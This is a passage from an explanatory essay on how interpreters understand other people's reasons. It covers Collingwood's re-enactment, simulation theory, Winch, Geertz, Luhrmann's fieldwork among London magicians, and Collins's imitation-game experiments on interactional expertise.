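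Basic empathy would not help an interpreter much with the knight. A bystander might see that he was angry and was reaching for his glove, but not why a remark about a horse called for a fight. To understand that, the bystander would have to think through the knight's reasons, which Stueber calls re-enactive empathy. Brain studies suggest that thinking about people's beliefs and reasons relies on different areas from mirroring their faces and movements. A historian can use only re-enactive empathy, since he or she cannot observe the knight.

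### Collingwood and the emperor's edict

The term "re-enactment" comes from *The Idea of History*, by the English philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood. His example is a historian reading an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman laws. Translating every word is not enough to understand the edict as a historian should. The historian must also see the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what the emperor could have done, and see the reasons for choosing one course over the others.

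Collingwood does not say what the edict orders, but suppose it forbids the bakers of Rome to leave their trade. The historian would have to learn that the people of the city expected the state to feed them, and that bakers had been leaving. The emperor could have paid the bakers more, put slaves in the bakeries, cut the bread ration or forced the bakers to stay. A modern reader may think higher pay was the obvious answer, and should then ask whether the treasury could afford it and whether the idea would have occurred to the emperor. If it never did, a historian who imagines him rejecting higher pay has not re-enacted his actual reasoning.

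Re-enactment therefore depends on evidence, and Collingwood thought this was true even of one's own past. He describes a man who remembers walking in a garden at night, wrestling with a thought. The man may clearly remember the smell of the flowers and the feel of the wind, but these are a poor guide to what he was thinking, and he will probably substitute a later idea for the original. To be sure what he thought, he needs something like a letter he wrote at the time. Politicians make the same mistake in their memoirs when they remember the emotions of a crisis well but credit themselves with policies they adopted afterwards. According to Retz's *Empathy and History*, Dray made the same point about the Victorian prime minister Benjamin Disraeli. Dray held that a historian has to read Disraeli's dispatches, letters and speeches to see the problem as he saw it, and that simply asking "What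 would I have done?" is not enough.

Collingwood also claimed that a historian who re-enacts a thought performs the very same act of thinking as the original thinker. Suppose someone thinks for five seconds that two angles of a triangle are equal. Collingwood counted this as one act of thought, because dividing it into five or ten would be arbitrary. He held that if the thinker's attention wanders for three seconds and then returns, the same act revives. He saw no reason why it could not also revive after two thousand years, or in another person's mind. On his view, a modern reader who follows Euclid's proof can think Euclid's thought, not just one like it.

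According to Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, other philosophers have largely ignored this claim, and almost all who discuss it have rejected it. The move from one person to another does look weak, since the interrupted thought may be a single act because the same person was thinking it throughout. However, historians don't need the claim. A historian can follow the emperor's reasoning without literally sharing his act of thought, just as two pianists can play the same sonata without giving the same performance.

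A historian who re-enacts Thomas Becket's thoughts does not become Becket either. Collingwood pointed out that the historian knows the thoughts are Becket's and has other thoughts by which to judge them. To understand Plato's argument, readers have to think it through themselves and ask whether it is true. A historian could likewise follow the emperor's reasons for holding the bakers to their trade and conclude that the policy was bad.

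### Gordon, Heal and Goldman

The current debate began in 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately argued that people understand each other by simulation rather than by applying a theory. Alvin Goldman developed another version three years later. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Gordon's example of imagining the sound of footsteps in the basement. Someone who wonders how they would react pretends that the sound is real, asks "What shall I do now?", and reaches an answer much as they would make a real decision, without needing a theory about people who hear footsteps.

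Goldman described simulation as a mental process in which an interpreter feeds pretend beliefs and desires into their own decision-making. The decision-making runs "off-line", so it produces a decision but no action. The interpreter then notices the decision and attributes it to the other person. This gives the right answer if both people start from similar states and then go through the same kind of process. The interpreter does not need to know how the process works, just as a cook can find out what an oven does to a cake by baking another one, without knowing any chemistry.

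On Goldman's account, interpreters have to recognise their own mental states by looking inward. Gordon disagreed, pointing out that people find out whether they believe that Neptune has rings by asking themselves whether it has rings, not by examining their minds. He extended this to other people, arguing that to say Mary believes Neptune has rings is to assert, while simulating Mary, that it has them. Heal objected that people also say things like "If Mary believes that, she will buy a telescope", where the speaker asserts nothing about Neptune. Gordon admitted that his account did not yet cover every sentence of this kind, but Davies was not convinced that the problem was insoluble.

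Heal's own version, which she called co-cognition, gives the interpreter less to imagine. The interpreter thinks about the problem the other person faces and pays little attention to the other person's mind. Deonna and Nanay, in *Simulation vs. Theory-Theory*, contrast this with Gordon's approach, in which the interpreter tries to work through the problem as the other person would. For example, suppose Anna wants to predict what answer a friend will get when he multiplies 17 by 6. On Heal's approach, she would do the multiplication herself and predict 102. If she knew that he always forgot to carry, on Gordon's approach she would skip the carrying too and predict 62.

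Heal's approach works well when an interpreter can assume that the other person will reason competently about a shared problem. It seems less suitable for someone whose standards of reasoning are very different. Gordon's approach is more flexible, but Anna can copy her friend's mistake only because she already knows he makes it.

### Finding out what to imagine

A general objection to simulation is that an interpreter who wants to discover what someone believes has to begin by imagining that person's beliefs, which seems to require knowing them already. Setting aside one's own attitudes raises the same problem. Suppose a man who hates spending money wonders whether a colleague will take a taxi home in the rain. If he imagines being in her place, his thrift may lead him to predict that she will walk. He should leave his thrift out, but he would know to do that only if he already knew that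 she did not share it.

In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon considers three ways to begin simulating another person. Interpreters could set aside all their own attitudes, but then they would have nothing to reason from. They could keep all of them, but then they would never understand anyone who differed from them. Gordon prefers a third option, in which interpreters start with their own attitudes and change them whenever the other person does something unexpected. He compares this to the way computers compress video by assuming that each frame will be the same as the one before and storing only the differences.

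When we see someone walking towards a puddle, for example, we assume that they can see it and want to stay dry, so we expect them to walk round it. We are usually right. If they splash straight through it, we look for a difference between them and us. Similarly, the thrifty man can predict that his colleague will walk, see her hail a taxi, and learn that she minds the fare less than he would.

This works because neighbours have so much in common that only a few corrections are needed. But a historian might assume that the knight would laugh off the remark, and then read that he issued a challenge. The historian now knows that the assumption was wrong, but not why. The knight may have felt dishonoured, or hated his friend, or been drunk. Spaulding, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, notes that indefinitely many combinations of beliefs and desires could lead to the same behaviour, and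 that simulation alone gives the interpreter no way to choose between them or to know when to stop looking. The objection therefore shows that simulation cannot supply all its own materials, but not that it is useless once an interpreter has some from elsewhere.

Another objection is that nobody can put themselves in the place of someone from a distant culture, which is the point of Winch's example of the knight. Stueber replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empathy that cultural distance shows only that interpreters need more information before they start imagining. This seems right as far as it goes, but a theory-theorist will ask why an interpreter who has all this information still needs to imagine anything.

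### Stueber's argument that re-enactment is necessary

Hempel would have said that re-enactment might suggest an explanation but could not help to justify one. Stueber sided with Collingwood in *The Psychological Basis of Historical Explanation* (2002) and argued the case more fully in his book *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006).

1. To explain an action by a person's beliefs and desires, an interpreter has to see them as the person's reasons for acting.
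2. To see them as reasons, the interpreter has to judge which of the person's other thoughts were relevant.
3. An interpreter can judge this only by thinking the matter through from the person's position.
4. So an interpreter who explains an action by someone's reasons has to re-enact their thinking.

The first premise matters because beliefs and desires can cause something without being reasons for it. Suppose the knight intends to throw down his glove at the end of a speech, but the thought of doing so makes his hand shake so badly that he drops it halfway through. His beliefs and desires caused him to drop it, but they were not his reasons for dropping it. An interpreter who looked only for causes might miss the difference.

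Levin questions whether people have to be rational for us to understand them in this way. Someone who has gone back three times to check a door was locked can make sense of a person who goes back ten times, although neither is being reasonable. This correction is fair but barely weakens Stueber's position because, as Levin recognises, empathy may be especially useful for predicting people who are irrational in ways we can imagine being ourselves.

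The second premise, which comes from the frame problem, is hard to deny. Levin accepts that an interpreter may never be able to work out from formal rules alone whether the knight should be thinking about his oath or his horse.

She objects mainly to the third premise. There may be rough principles about what people with certain interests and values will find important, such as that a man who has sworn to keep the peace will usually think of his oath before he fights. If re-enactment leads to accurate predictions, she argues, there are presumably regularities of this kind that it tracks, and a theorist could in principle learn them. Stueber can answer that nobody has come close to writing them all down, and that a historian would still have to judge whether the oath mattered more than the insult on this occasion. This shows that interpreters currently have no good substitute for re-enactment,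 but it leaves open whether there could be one.

Hutto argues in *Understanding reasons without reenactment* that knowing a person's story is often enough to understand their reasons, and that Stueber has not produced a convincing case in which it is not. Suppose a chronicle tells us that the knight's father ignored an insult and that the neighbours mocked the family for years. The knight's challenge now makes sense, and many readers would not feel that they had imagined being him. A defender of Stueber could reply that they had done so without noticing, since they had to see why the mockery mattered more than the weather or the price of wheat. Examples seem unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the reader understands the knight and disagree only about how.

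Stueber's other argument concerns what it takes for a thought to be *my* reason. Suppose I express dissatisfaction with President Clinton because I believe he had an affair. Linda's belief that he had one could not be my reason, because I act on my own beliefs. Stueber concludes that to understand how the belief could be Linda's reason, I have to imagine having it myself. Levin replies that people giving reasons do not usually mention their beliefs. They say "because he had an affair", which is about Clinton. When people later explain something they used to think, they may mention the belief, but they can do so without imagining that they still hold it. They could treat Linda's belief the same way.

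Levin's objections leave re-enactment as the best method that most interpreters have for judging relevance, without making it the only possible one.

### Whether simulation is a theory in disguise

Theory-theorists also reply that simulation may itself involve a theory. Suppose a historian imagines thinking, "I believe that he insulted me, and I want to keep my standing." Something in the historian's mind then leads to the conclusion "I intend to challenge him." A theory of knights might contain a principle that leads from the same beliefs and desires to the same intention. On some accounts of unstated knowledge, a person knows a principle if part of their mind plays the role that the principle would play in a proof. On these accounts, the historian would be applying a theory, and the dispute would be over.

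Davies calls this the threat of collapse, and his solution is to specify more carefully what the simulator imagines. The historian should imagine having the person's belief, and so think "He insulted me", which is a thought about the friend, rather than "I believe that he insulted me", which is a thought about a mind. The reasoning that follows is about insults and what to do about them, and whatever knowledge guides it is not a theory of psychology.

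The solution works, but it makes the two views hard to tell apart by experiment. In a 1983 study, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds said Maxi would look in the box, while younger children said he would look in the cupboard, where the chocolate really was. A theory-theorist can say the older children have acquired a better theory of belief, and a simulation theorist can say they have become better at setting aside what they know.

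Psychologists then asked children about their own past beliefs. Children who make the mistake about Maxi also tend to make it about their own earlier false beliefs, which seems to count against simulation if people can simply observe their own minds. Paul Harris replied that remembering an old belief also requires setting aside a present one. He has more difficulty explaining why some of these children can correctly report what they used to want but not what they used to believe. In 1994, Davies still found the evidence inconclusive. Gordon notes that the same uncertainty affects inverse planning, because its developers acknowledged that interpreters might be running their own planning in reverse instead of using a theory of how people plan.

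### Experiences the interpreter has never had

Collingwood did not think historians could re-enact everything. "We shall never know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus", he wrote, although we can know what Epicurus thought there. Jackson's scientist Mary, who has never left her black-and-white room, is in a similar position when she tries to imagine somebody else seeing red. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this problem affects some of life's most important decisions, because people without children cannot know what having one would be like for them, and so cannot rationally decide on that basis whether to become parents. If they cannot imagine this for themselves, they presumably cannot imagine it for anyone else.

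But Mary can understand a great deal without knowing what red looks like. She can re-enact a driver's reasons for stopping at a red light, because she knows the rule, knows that he can tell the lights apart and assumes that he wants to avoid an accident. She would find it harder to re-enact his decision to buy a red coat because he loved the colour. Some philosophers therefore separate empathy with a person's reasons from empathy with their experiences. The two often overlap. A historian who had never felt shame could learn that the knight wanted to avoid it, but might not see why he would risk his life to do so.

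The most obvious way to make up for a missing experience is to ask people who have had it. This is one reason to record the testimony of Holocaust survivors while they are still alive. An interpreter can also partly understand an experience they haven't had. Someone who has been humiliated at work probably has a better idea of the knight's shame than someone who has never been humiliated.

Finally, an interpreter can build up an unfamiliar experience from familiar ones, which some philosophers call empathic scaffolding. A person who has never been to war might start with the fear they felt in a near-accident, add a cold night without sleep, and take away the knowledge that it would be over by morning. The result will be incomplete and may be wrong even if it is vivid, so it would be sensible to check it with a soldier. This method is more useful for long and complicated experiences, such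 as war or parenthood, than for simple sensations such as seeing red, which Mary could not build up from greys.

### Combining simulation with theory

Most philosophers in the debate now think that people use both simulation and theory. Spaulding explains the problems with relying on only one. Someone who used only theory would have to find the right principle, check that it applies and look for exceptions, then do the same for everyone else in the room. Someone who used only simulation could avoid much of this work, but would have no way to choose among all the states of mind that might explain what a person did.

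Deonna and Nanay ask what makes imagining something a good reason to attribute it to another person. If the interpreter needs a psychological theory to justify that step, the account is a hybrid of simulation and theory. If imagining is enough by itself, the account is pure simulation. Pure simulation is easiest to defend for people we know well. A woman who is nearly always right about her sister may be justified in trusting her imagination, even if she has no idea why it works. A historian has no such record with knights, and so needs an independent reason to think that a particular knight reasoned about insults the way the historian does when imagining the knight's beliefs.

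Spaulding argues that simulation is reliable only when the two people are fairly similar. Her example is Edward Snowden, who gave journalists thousands of secret documents about American surveillance in 2013. An interpreter who cares more about privacy than safety, and would take similar risks for it, may understand his decision by imagining being in his position. Spaulding thinks others would do better to reason from what they know about the intelligence agency, the law and people who take such risks. Simulation may not require this much similarity, since an interpreter who learns how Snowden ranked privacy and safety can adopt his ranking in imagination. But the interpreter has to learn that ranking first, and people who assume that someone is like them are often wrong about how similar they are.

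Sometimes an interpreter knows what a person's motives were but still cannot simulate his thinking. A school shooter may leave a manifesto that sets out his motives, and a reader may understand every sentence without seeing how any of it could be a reason to kill children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that in such cases we may have to give up trying to understand the person from the inside. We can still say that people who are isolated or depressed sometimes do such things, which explains a little about the shooting but does not make his reasons easier to understand.

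## Immersion: learning a way of life by taking part or by talking

A historian has to know what knights counted as a slight, whether they reason from general laws about how knights behave or imagine being one. Anyone who grew up in a knight's household would have known this already. Immersion is the attempt to learn a way of life from within, as that person did.

### Three kinds of immersion

People use the word "immersion" for several things. The most obvious is taking part in the practice, as a squire did when he served his lord at table, looked after the horses, trained with weapons and eventually fought. Another is long conversation with those who take part. The household chaplain never fought a duel, but he spent years hearing knights boast, complain and confess, and may have known as well as any squire which remarks would end in a fight. A third is staged imitation, in which the interpreter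 copies other people's situation for a limited time, as a modern enthusiast does by putting on armour and riding at someone with a blunted lance.

The squire had an advantage over the historian because people corrected his mistakes, and the chaplain had one because he could ask questions. An hour with a talkative knight would teach a historian to include honour in a list of possible motives, which Bayes' theorem cannot supply. A few years in the knight's company would teach the historian roughly how much a man would risk for honour. Conversation also helps with simulation, since it is the easiest way to find out what to imagine.

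Staged imitation provides sensations, such as the weight of the armour and the narrow view through a visor, but it can mislead people about everything else. In *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, the psychologists Arielle Silverman, Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven had sighted students do simple tasks in blindfolds. These students then judged blind people to be less capable of working and living independently than other students did. They had experienced only the first few minutes of blindness, which are a poor guide to life after years of getting used to it. The enthusiast in armour has a similar problem, because he can go home afterwards and nobody will despise him if he decides not to fight.

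### Winch on the participants' own rules

Peter Winch gave the best-known argument that an observer needs something like the squire's or the chaplain's knowledge. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), he contrasted the study of society with the study of nature. Botanists alone decide which plants belong to the same kind, but people who pray, trade or fight duels have their own rules about what counts as doing the same thing again. Winch's example is the parable in which a Pharisee and a tax collector both pray in the temple. The Pharisee thanks God that he is better than other men, and the tax collector asks for mercy. Whether they are doing the same thing is a religious question, and a sociologist who records two instances of prayer has already answered it, perhaps without noticing.

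The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To find a regularity in what people do, an observer has to count separate acts as acts of the same kind.
2. When people act according to rules, their own rules determine which acts are of the same kind.
3. So an observer who does not grasp those rules cannot identify the regularities that a social science is supposed to explain.

This is a problem for Hempel's general laws, because only the knights' own standards can settle which remarks were slights. Winch did not think more data would help. He wrote that someone might know how likely each Chinese word is to follow the others and still not understand Chinese, or even realise that it was a language.

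None of this requires the observer to become a participant. Winch allowed social scientists to use concepts unknown to the people they study, as long as the scientists can explain them through concepts those people use. His example is "liquidity preference", the economists' term for wanting to hold wealth as cash. Business people seldom talk about it, but an economist can explain it in terms of money, cost and risk, which they often talk about. An economist therefore doesn't need to run a business to use the term, but must know what business people mean by a risk.

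Winch did make one stronger demand, that a sociologist of religion must have some religious feeling and a historian of art some aesthetic sense. Knowing the rules is apparently not enough if the observer cannot see why anyone would care about them. But "some religious feeling" is much less than church membership, and an atheist who has felt awe or guilt might have enough of it.

The argument seems right about what people are doing, but it does not explain why they do it. A knight may know that the rules call for a challenge but issue one because he is drunk, so an observer who understands the rules still needs evidence about this particular man. Winch's view became much more controversial when he later applied it to the oracles of the Azande, a people of Central Africa.

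### Geertz on local and analytic concepts

Anthropologists had practised immersion for decades before Winch wrote. Bronisław Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands during the First World War, did much to make long residence and fluency in the local language standard in the profession. Many readers believed he had an unusual gift for sympathy, but his private diary, which his widow published in 1967, shows that he was often bored, irritable and contemptuous of the islanders.

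The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz discussed the diary in *"From the Native's Point of View"* (1974). He asked how Malinowski could have understood the islanders without feeling close to them, and answered with a distinction taken from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. People naturally use "experience-near" concepts, such as "love", to describe what they and others feel and think, while specialists use "experience-distant" concepts for their own purposes, such as "object cathexis", a psychoanalytic term for investing emotional energy in someone. An ethnographer who used only local concepts would write about witchcraft as a witch would, and one who used only analytic concepts would write about it as a geometer would. Geertz thought ethnographers should go back and forth between the two.

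One of Geertz's cases is a young Javanese man whose wife had suddenly died. The man greeted everybody with a fixed smile, apologised formally for her absence, and used mystical techniques to try to even out his feelings. Geertz interpreted this behaviour through two pairs of Javanese words, one for inward and outward and the other for refined and coarse. The man was trying to be refined both inwardly and outwardly, so the smile and the meditation were parts of the same effort. They did not show that he was hiding his grief or felt little, as a European visitor might suppose. Geertz could understand this without feeling the man's grief, or even what it is like to smooth grief away. He compared this kind of understanding to getting a joke or grasping a proverb.

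Geertz spent long periods in Java learning the language and talking to people. Although he is sometimes read as an opponent of immersion, he rejected only the idea that it works by bringing the ethnographer's feelings into line with other people's. The more serious difficulty is how anyone else can check the result, since an ethnographer who moves skilfully between two vocabularies can still read too much into the local one. The anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano complained in 1986 that Geertz's essay on cockfighting in Bali attributes all sorts of experiences to "the Balinese" without showing that any particular Balinese person had them.

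### Luhrmann among the magicians

Tanya Luhrmann studied magic and witchcraft by taking part in them. In the early 1980s, as a graduate student in anthropology, she joined several groups in and around London whose members practised ritual magic or called themselves witches. Most were educated, middle-class people with ordinary jobs. Luhrmann read their books, attended their rituals, did their daily meditation and visualisation exercises, and went through their initiations. Her book *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989) describes how such people come to believe that a ritual can affect events in the world.

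Luhrmann found that newcomers seldom came to believe in magic through argument. They first learned to look for patterns, such as a dream that seemed to match something that happened the next day. They picked up a vocabulary for describing these patterns, and the exercises gave them vivid images and strong feelings that the vocabulary seemed to fit. Eventually magic became a natural way to explain things, and they found arguments to defend it. Luhrmann called this gradual and often unnoticed change "interpretive drift".

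She experienced some of this herself. Her mental images grew sharper, and she started to notice the kinds of coincidence that magicians do. She had been reading a novel about King Arthur's Britain, and she later described waking one morning to see six druids standing at her window. They vanished when she sat up.

Luhrmann was not converted to the belief that rituals affect the physical world, and she acknowledged that as an anthropologist she had strong reasons not to be. But she had acquired some of the magicians' habits of attention and some of their experiences, which gave her an insight that someone who only watched and took notes could easily have missed. Many of the magicians who said they saw things were neither lying nor speaking figuratively, and a person could learn to have such experiences by practising. A later experiment by Luhrmann and colleagues supports this. They randomly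 assigned Christians to spend a month on either imaginative prayer or recorded lectures about the Bible, and those who prayed reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences.

The druids at the window are not evidence for magic, and an interpreter who took them as evidence would be undergoing the drift instead of studying it. Because the change is gradual and often unnoticed, an interpreter may not be able to tell from the inside how far it has gone. Luhrmann had field notes from before it began and a university department to go back to. Unlike most magicians, she also knew throughout that she would have to explain magic to people who thought it was nonsense.

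### Interactional expertise

Luhrmann took part in nearly everything the magicians did. The sociologist Harry Collins could not do the same with the physicists he studied, who were building detectors for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as the collision of two stars. Collins first interviewed them in 1972. From the mid-1990s he went to almost all their conferences and workshops, and for about ten years he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls that he could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper, but he could discuss the physics competently over lunch.

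He called this ability interactional expertise, and contrasted it with the contributory expertise of people who can do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the idea back to Winch, who held that a group's concepts and its activities are inseparable. In Winch's example, the concept of a germ would make no sense if surgeons still operated in bloodstained waistcoats, and without the concept, surgeons' scrubbing would look like an empty ritual. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, accepts this for a society as a whole but not for each of its members. Most people who understand what a germ is have never scrubbed for an operation, but they have grown up among people who talk as if germs were real and wash their hands accordingly.

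An argument Collins had in 2000 gives some idea of the level he meant. Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, wanted to go ahead with detectors 4 kilometres long. Collins, relying on the views of a disaffected scientist, maintained that the physicists first needed to do more research on noise with their 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the noise in the prototype was already low enough, because the new detectors would be a hundred times longer and the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity.

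This sounds decisive, and readers who follow it may feel they understand the physics. Collins suggests that they ask themselves what they would have said next. Collins himself asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector. Barish said that it had not, and that the large detectors would need more light. He agreed that the new arrangement could bring new kinds of noise, but considered them a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle. Someone who had only read a clear explanation of the detector would probably not have thought to ask about power recycling.

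### The imitation game

To test whether somebody had interactional expertise, Collins and Robert Evans adapted the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. Three players communicate by typed messages. The judge and one other player, who answers naturally, belong to the group whose way of life is in question. The third player is an outsider pretending to belong. The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, compares each pair of answers, and then says who they think the pretender is, how confident they are and why.

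*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes the first experiments, which concerned colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Colour-blind people have spent their lives hearing others talk about red cars and green lights, so they should be able to pass as people who see colours normally. People without perfect pitch rarely hear much from those who have it, so a judge with perfect pitch should be able to tell that they are pretending.

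As a control, the researchers also ran both games in reverse. People with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind, and people with perfect pitch pretended to lack it. The theory predicts that each reversed game will have the opposite result to the original, because people who see colours spend little time listening to the colour-blind, while people with perfect pitch are surrounded by people without it.

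| Pretender | Pretends to | Immersed in the other group's talk? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind | See colours normally | Yes | Judge can only guess |
| Sees colours normally | Be colour-blind | No | Judge identifies the pretender |
| Lacks perfect pitch | Have perfect pitch | No | Judge identifies the pretender |
| Has perfect pitch | Lack perfect pitch | Yes | Judge can only guess |

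The results fitted this pattern. Judges could tell pretenders from real members only when the pretenders had not been immersed in the group's talk. The reversed games matter because judges who ask weak questions also end up guessing, so if every pretender had passed, the experiment might have shown only that the game was too easy.

The researchers then tested people who had been blind since early childhood. Collins and Evans doubted that talk alone would be enough in this case and hoped to find the point at which it failed, but to their surprise they didn't find it. A sighted judge could ask, for example, how far over the line a tennis ball has to land for the umpire to be sure that it is out. Blind people pretending to be sighted answered convincingly, whereas sighted people pretending to be blind did much worse. Something similar may hold wherever one group has to live in another's world.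 Collins mentions W. E. B. Du Bois, who observed that Black servants in America had to understand white households, while their employers did not need to understand them.

Two critics, Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima, thought the game tested the judges as much as the pretenders. Colour-blind judges know, for example, that others wrongly imagine them telling traffic lights apart only by position, so they can set a trap. A judge who has always seen colours without having to think about it may not know what to ask. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge affects the outcome. But they point out that colour-blind judges can set the trap only because they know how people with normal vision think, which is itself interactional expertise. They add that even a weak question needs a plausible answer. Both replies are reasonable, but they do not settle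 how much of a colour-blind pretender's success came from the pretender's knowledge and how much from the judge's lack of imagination.

In a later experiment, *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people the same question, which was how they would cross a busy junction. Each person answered once as themselves and once while pretending to belong to the other group. A nearly blind person pretending to be sighted talked about checking the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver turning right. A sighted person pretending to be blind mentioned listening for traffic and for the beeping of the crossing. A blind person answering as themselves explained that cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane are useful because they shield a pedestrian from cars turning left.

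The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who seldom met anyone blind, and 39 sighted specialists who taught blind people to get around. They read or listened to the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The researchers scored the judges on a scale where zero is no better than guessing. An unbiased judge who scored 0.94 would be right about 68% of the time.

| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
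|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 (could be guessing) |
| Specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

As expected, blind judges were the best at spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind. But contrary to the theory, sighted judges also did better than chance at spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted. The specialists, who had an average of 13 years' experience, were not significantly better than other sighted people at recognising a genuine blind person. The genuine descriptions by blind people were nearly twice as long as the imitations, which may have made them easier to spot, although sighted judges had the same clue and benefited less from it.

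This supports Collins and Evans less strongly than their own experiments did. The test was also different, because nobody could ask a follow-up question and a pretender had only one chance to be convincing. Together, the experiments make it likely that talk teaches people a great deal about lives they do not share, but they do not establish that it can teach them everything a judge might ask about.

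### Collins's own test

Collins also played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second physicist in the field and Collins each answered them by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. Some later accounts overstate the result by saying that all seven chose him.

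Collins and Evans explain that the physicist in the test could not ask for mathematics or ask about personal history, such as who had supervised Collins's doctorate, and that the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. So Collins passed as someone who could discuss the physics, as he had claimed he could.

By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year, and wondered how much he had forgotten. He took the same kind of test again, with eight new questions and more participants. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work also answered the questions. Markers weren't told who wrote each answer. They gave each one between one and four points, so the highest possible total was 32.

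| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as each other, and well above physicists who worked nearby. A physics degree evidently did not make up for a lack of time spent with this group. The two social scientists who knew little about the field gave everybody much the same mark. This was a small test of one person, who also designed it, but it is hard to see how someone who had only memorised the jargon could have scored 25.

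While marking the answers, Collins discovered that some of his knowledge was out of date. One question asked why a future detector should be underground. He thought the physicists had all got part of the answer wrong, but after many enquiries he found that the mistake was his. Ten years earlier, specialists had worried about changes in gravity caused by moving air. They had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

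Collins thought it was a more serious loss that he no longer knew many of the people in the field. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves had been discredited, published a paper with new evidence for them. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. An outsider could not have told from the paper that physicists no longer took Weber seriously. When the first real detection came in 2015, Collins looked through 104 emails from the first two days and found that he knew only about 20 of the 45 people who had written them. He could follow what the others said, but often could not tell how seriously to take it. He could have caught up on the technical points with a few phone calls, but getting to know the people would have taken years.

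### Whether talk is enough without a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with Collins about this for more than twenty years, did not believe anyone could understand a practice through talk alone. In his view, expertise comes from using one's body skilfully in the world. Words such as "chair" mean what they do to us because our knees bend and we get tired of standing. Someone who had learned only the words would have nothing to connect them to. Dreyfus accepted that this view implied a sports coach who had never played at the highest level could not be much good.

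Collins replies that Dreyfus has confused a community with its members. A community of creatures that could not sit would have no word for a chair, and nobody could learn to talk about tennis if nobody had ever played it. But one person who cannot sit can learn what a chair is from people who can. Collins applies this to Wittgenstein's talking lion, which we could not understand because it would have learned to talk among lions. If a lion cub could converse and grew up with us, then "in spite of its funny legs" it would talk about chairs much as we do.

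His favourite human example is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled since birth but was completely fluent. Ribeiro and Lima object that Madeleine had plenty of bodily experience. She knew hunger and thirst, people washed and carried her, and she could feel loved or sad. Collins and Evans accept this, but ask how she could have come to understand all the things other people did and she could not, if not through conversation. This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks people must practise whatever they understand, but it does not show that a creature with no bodily experience at all could understand as much as she did.

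Collins's argument from the division of labour is stronger, because it doesn't depend on an unusual case. A physicist who designs mirrors for a detector usually cannot do the work of the colleague who analyses the data, but the two have to understand each other's work well enough to cooperate. Each practises one speciality and knows most of the others through talk. On this picture, the mirror designer has about one practical skill that Collins lacks. The philosopher Evan Selinger suggested that people may extrapolate from what they have done to what they have not. Collins answers that unless someone can say where extrapolation stops, any practical experience would be enough to understand any practice, and Dreyfus's coach would not need to have played the sport.

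Experiments with 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people, reported in the British magazine The Psychologist, found that language alone can give people a rich understanding of colour. The blind participants were less likely to associate an object with a particular colour, such as bananas with yellow. But they agreed with the sighted participants that two bananas probably have the same colour and two cars may not, and gave similar reasons.

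Ribeiro and Lima also argue that understanding deepens as immersion moves from talk alone, to talk combined with seeing the work, to doing the work. They cite trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Collins and Evans reply that this shows only that seeing the work helps people learn faster, and that more talk might have taught the trainees the same things. They may be right, but they could have given this reply whatever the trainees had said. Collins and Evans acknowledge that a defender of their view can blame any failed test on too little conversation, while a critic can say that anyone who passes picked something up by watching. Collins himself could have learned this way, since he had spent a good deal of time in laboratories.

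Collins does not claim that talk can teach everything, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle by discussing it. He also thinks it implausible that talking could enable someone to imagine giving birth or being tortured the way people who have been through it remember it, even if that person could answer every question correctly. He has withdrawn the suggestion that any creature brought up among people could learn their language, because cats and dogs grow up in human homes without learning it.

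Immersion in talk also requires that the talk exists and that the interpreter can hear it. Criminal gangs and some religious cults do not let outsiders listen. Soldiers who have fought at the front often will not describe it to people who were not there, and Collins suggests that this helps explain why each generation is willing to go to war again. Young people often hear patriotic talk instead, which makes war sound better than it is. A historian of knights has a similar problem, because poets and chroniclers often described knights' quarrels in ways meant to please the knights.

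## Two disputed cases: Zande oracles and the death of Captain Cook

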